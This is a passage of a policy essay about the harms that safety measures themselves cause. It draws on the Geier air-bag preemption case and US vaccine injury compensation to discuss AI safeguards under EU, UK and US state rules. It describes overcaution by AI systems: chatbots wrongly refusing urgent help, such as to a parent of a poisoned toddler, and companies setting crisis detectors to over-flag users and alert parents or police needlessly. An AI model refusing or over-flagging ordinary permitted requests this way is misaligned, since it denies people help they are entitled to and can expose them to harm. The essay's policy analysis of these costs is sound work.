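In 1992, Alexis Geier drove a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree and was seriously hurt. She was wearing her seat belt, but the car had no air bag, and she sued Honda for leaving one out. Honda had complied with a 1984 federal standard that at first required passive restraints, such as air bags or automatic belts, in only 10% of each manufacturer's new cars.

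In *Geier v. American Honda*, the Supreme Court ruled five to four in 2000 that federal law blocked the claim. The opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, has three main steps:

1. The federal safety law barred states from setting different standards, but it also provided that complying with a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law". Congress therefore meant to allow some lawsuits, especially those demanding more than a federal minimum.
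2. A lawsuit still cannot go ahead if it would obstruct the purpose of a federal rule.
3. The 1984 standard was not just a minimum. The Department of Transportation wanted a mix of devices, introduced gradually, and a duty to put air bags in all similar cars would have defeated that plan.

The Department had wanted a mix partly because air bags might injure children in small cars. It also feared a public backlash like the one against devices that stopped a car from starting until people buckled up. Drivers hated those devices, and in 1974 Congress banned the Department from requiring them. So the risk that air bags would hurt some people helped protect a company that had left them out.

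Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, thought lawsuits would not have frustrated the Department's aims. He objected that the majority relied on the history of the rule and the Department's commentary instead of the text of the law or the standard. The majority's approach does let a regulator's unstated aims block injured people's lawsuits. The Court later limited the effect of the decision when it refused to block a claim over a carmaker's choice of a lap belt, as Untereiner (2011) reports in *Supreme Court Rejects Implied Preemption Defense Concerning Imposition of State Tort Liability*. The federal rules had allowed that choice too, but the Court did not think preserving it was an important aim of the regulator.

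The same distinction could matter for AI. If a federal agency required crisis detectors to catch at least 90% of users in danger, a person harmed by a false alarm could probably still sue, because the company would be free to reduce false alarms. If the agency had deliberately accepted a certain number of false alarms to catch more people, a company could argue that a court would upset that balance by requiring fewer. An agency that sets such a standard should say whether it wants to block lawsuits and, if so, consider how injured people would be compensated.

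### Which mistakes the rules count

The main rules on platforms and AI differ in whether they cover harm done by the safeguard itself.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Harm from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 35 | In force | Platforms must consider effects on fundamental rights |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Covered as one of the system's risks |
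| UK Online Safety Act | Main safety duties in force since 2025 | Services must consider expression and privacy |
| New York companion law | In force since November 2025 | No specific duty |
| California companion law | In force since January 2026 | No specific duty |

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (European Board for Digital Services, *Report on systemic risks and mitigations*, 2026). A chatbot falls under these duties only if it is one of those services or part of one. Companies under these duties must assess the risks their services create, and Article 35 requires them to choose safety measures "with particular consideration to the impacts of such measures on fundamental rights". The Act lists age checks and parental controls among the possible measures (Council of the European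 Union, 2022). A company that adopts them must therefore consider the users they could harm, such as an adult who loses privacy because of an age check or a teenager whose abusive father uses the parental controls.

The Act also treats a company's own content moderation as a possible source of risk, requires the company to consider regional and linguistic differences, and makes it pay for an independent audit every year. Article 15 comes closest to counting false positives, because it requires companies to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation. But the Act sets no maximum error rate, and a company could report a low average without showing whose posts it removes by mistake.

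Article 9 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or medical devices, but not most ordinary chatbot conversations. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, the risk that remains after all safety measures must be acceptable for "each hazard" as well as overall. This requirement is useful for safeguards that do more good than harm. Under the same rule, a carmaker would have had to show that the risk its air bags posed to children was acceptable on its own, however many adults they saved. Developers must also consider whether a system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

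However, the article covers only risks that developers can reasonably reduce through design or information, and it doesn't define who counts as vulnerable, though a virologist probably wouldn't. It is also not yet binding. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that lawmakers in July postponed it to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

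The UK's Online Safety Act requires services to have particular regard to users' freedom of expression and privacy when they choose safety measures. The largest services, once the regulator Ofcom has put them in a special category, must also publish an assessment of how their measures affect both. The Act gives users a way to complain if a service gets their age wrong and blocks content as a result. As passed in 2023, however, the Act covers search engines and services where users can encounter each other's content, so a chatbot that is neither could fall outside it. The duties on expression and privacy also don't address physical injuries, such as those from a needless police visit that ends in violence.

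The US state laws concentrate on failures to act. New York and California both require companion chatbots to have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. California also lets people injured because a company broke the law sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A user who wasn't shown a hotline when they should have been might therefore have a claim, but showing one unnecessarily breaks no rule. A cautious company will therefore set its detector to flag more people. The extra flags do little damage if the company only shows a banner, but more if it also contacts parents or the police.

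From July 2027, California will require companies to report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. The total will not separate warranted referrals from false alarms, which can easily be the majority. If the state also required companies to have clinicians review a random sample of referrals, it could estimate how many were false alarms.

### Reports and appeals

Regulators must learn about injuries before they can act on them. NHTSA looked for air bag deaths itself, while US health agencies let anyone report an illness after vaccination to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, even without knowing whether the vaccine caused it. Many of these illnesses turn out to be coincidences, so researchers use the reports to find possible problems and then test those with better data.

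AI has nothing comparable for injuries from safeguards. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. A refusal to help a parent with a poisoned toddler would not normally count. The EU's AI Act defines serious incidents more broadly, including deaths that a system causes indirectly. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, so a company that learned of a death caused by a wrongful refusal might have to report it. A separate reporting duty covers high-risk systems, but lawmakers postponed the chapter that defines those systems, so this duty may produce few reports before December 2027.

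Even a broad duty to report would miss cases the company never learns about. A parent who gets no help from a chatbot will call someone else, and the doctor who treats the child may not ask about the chatbot. Poison centers and emergency departments could record whether people had asked an AI system first and what it said. This would cost little and would include people who never complain to the company.

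Appeals work better for mistakes that do little damage before they are corrected. Under the Digital Services Act, users have at least six months to challenge, free of charge, a platform's decision to remove their posts or suspend their account. The platform may not use software alone to decide the appeal. An adult whom ChatGPT has mistaken for a teenager can regain full access in a similar way. But an appeal cannot undo a message already sent to an abusive father, and a parent in an emergency has no time for one. The share of appeals that succeed is also a poor estimate of the error rate, since many people with a good case never appeal and those who do are not typical.

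### Compensation without proof of fault

Reyes-Quintana needed three operations and received no compensation, because the air bag that broke her arm was good for passengers in general. People injured by vaccines in the United States, however, can be compensated without proving that anyone was at fault. Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986 in response to lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine, which had driven some manufacturers out of the market.

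The injured person files a claim against the government, and a specialist judge called a special master decides it. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon after vaccination they must appear. If a case matches the table, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused the injury unless the government proves otherwise. In other cases, the injured person must prove that the vaccine caused the injury. The program covers medical costs and lost earnings, and pays $250,000 for a death and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. It also covers reasonable legal fees, even for many unsuccessful claims.

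A tax of 75 cents on each dose, for every disease it prevents, funds the vaccine injury compensation program. Since 1988, the program has paid more than $5 billion to over 11,000 people and dismissed roughly as many claims. In recent decades, it has made about one award for every million doses. In return, manufacturers get strong protection from lawsuits. People must generally go through the program before they sue, and the Supreme Court held in 2011 that the 1986 law creating the program bars claims that a vaccine's design was defective.

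A similar fund for AI safeguards could help someone injured by a justified policy without requiring them to show that a better design existed. Endörfer argues that Jeb, the farmer hit by debris from a plane, is owed compensation even if the flights should continue, and the same reasoning applies to a teenager harmed by an alert that protects others. A company that could pay for occasional injuries might also be less likely to remove a useful feature to avoid lawsuits.

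The main difficulty is proving what caused the injury. A vaccine is given to a particular person on a particular day, and the table of vaccine injuries is based on decades of research. An AI company might not know that a refusal harmed someone, and nobody has measured how often refusals lead to injuries. Without a table, the fund would have to investigate each claim almost as a court does. It would also have to decide whether to pay for grief over a lost companion or for work that a virologist could not finish.

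Vaccine injuries are also rare enough for a small tax to cover. At one award per million doses, a tax of 75 cents a dose raises at least $750,000 per award. In the earlier example of parental alerts, 68 alerts per million conversations went to parents who would make things worse. If each led to a valid claim, a charge of 75 cents per conversation would raise only about $11,000 per claim. The 68 is invented, and a company would need the real figure before it could set a charge.

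Another objection is that companies might pay into the fund and stop improving their safeguards, especially if they also received protection from lawsuits. Companies can change an AI filter overnight, without the government approval that vaccine manufacturers need for each product. Congress could reduce this risk by charging more to companies whose safeguards cause more injuries and by letting people sue when a safer design was available. But allowing those lawsuits would weaken the legal protection, which is a large part of what companies would want in exchange for paying.

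A narrow fund would avoid much of this. It could cover only injuries that follow an action the company has on record, such as an alert to a parent or a call to the police. The log would show when the company acted, and hospital or police records could show what happened next. Refusals leave no such records, so the fund would not help the parent who was refused advice after a toddler drank something from under the sink.
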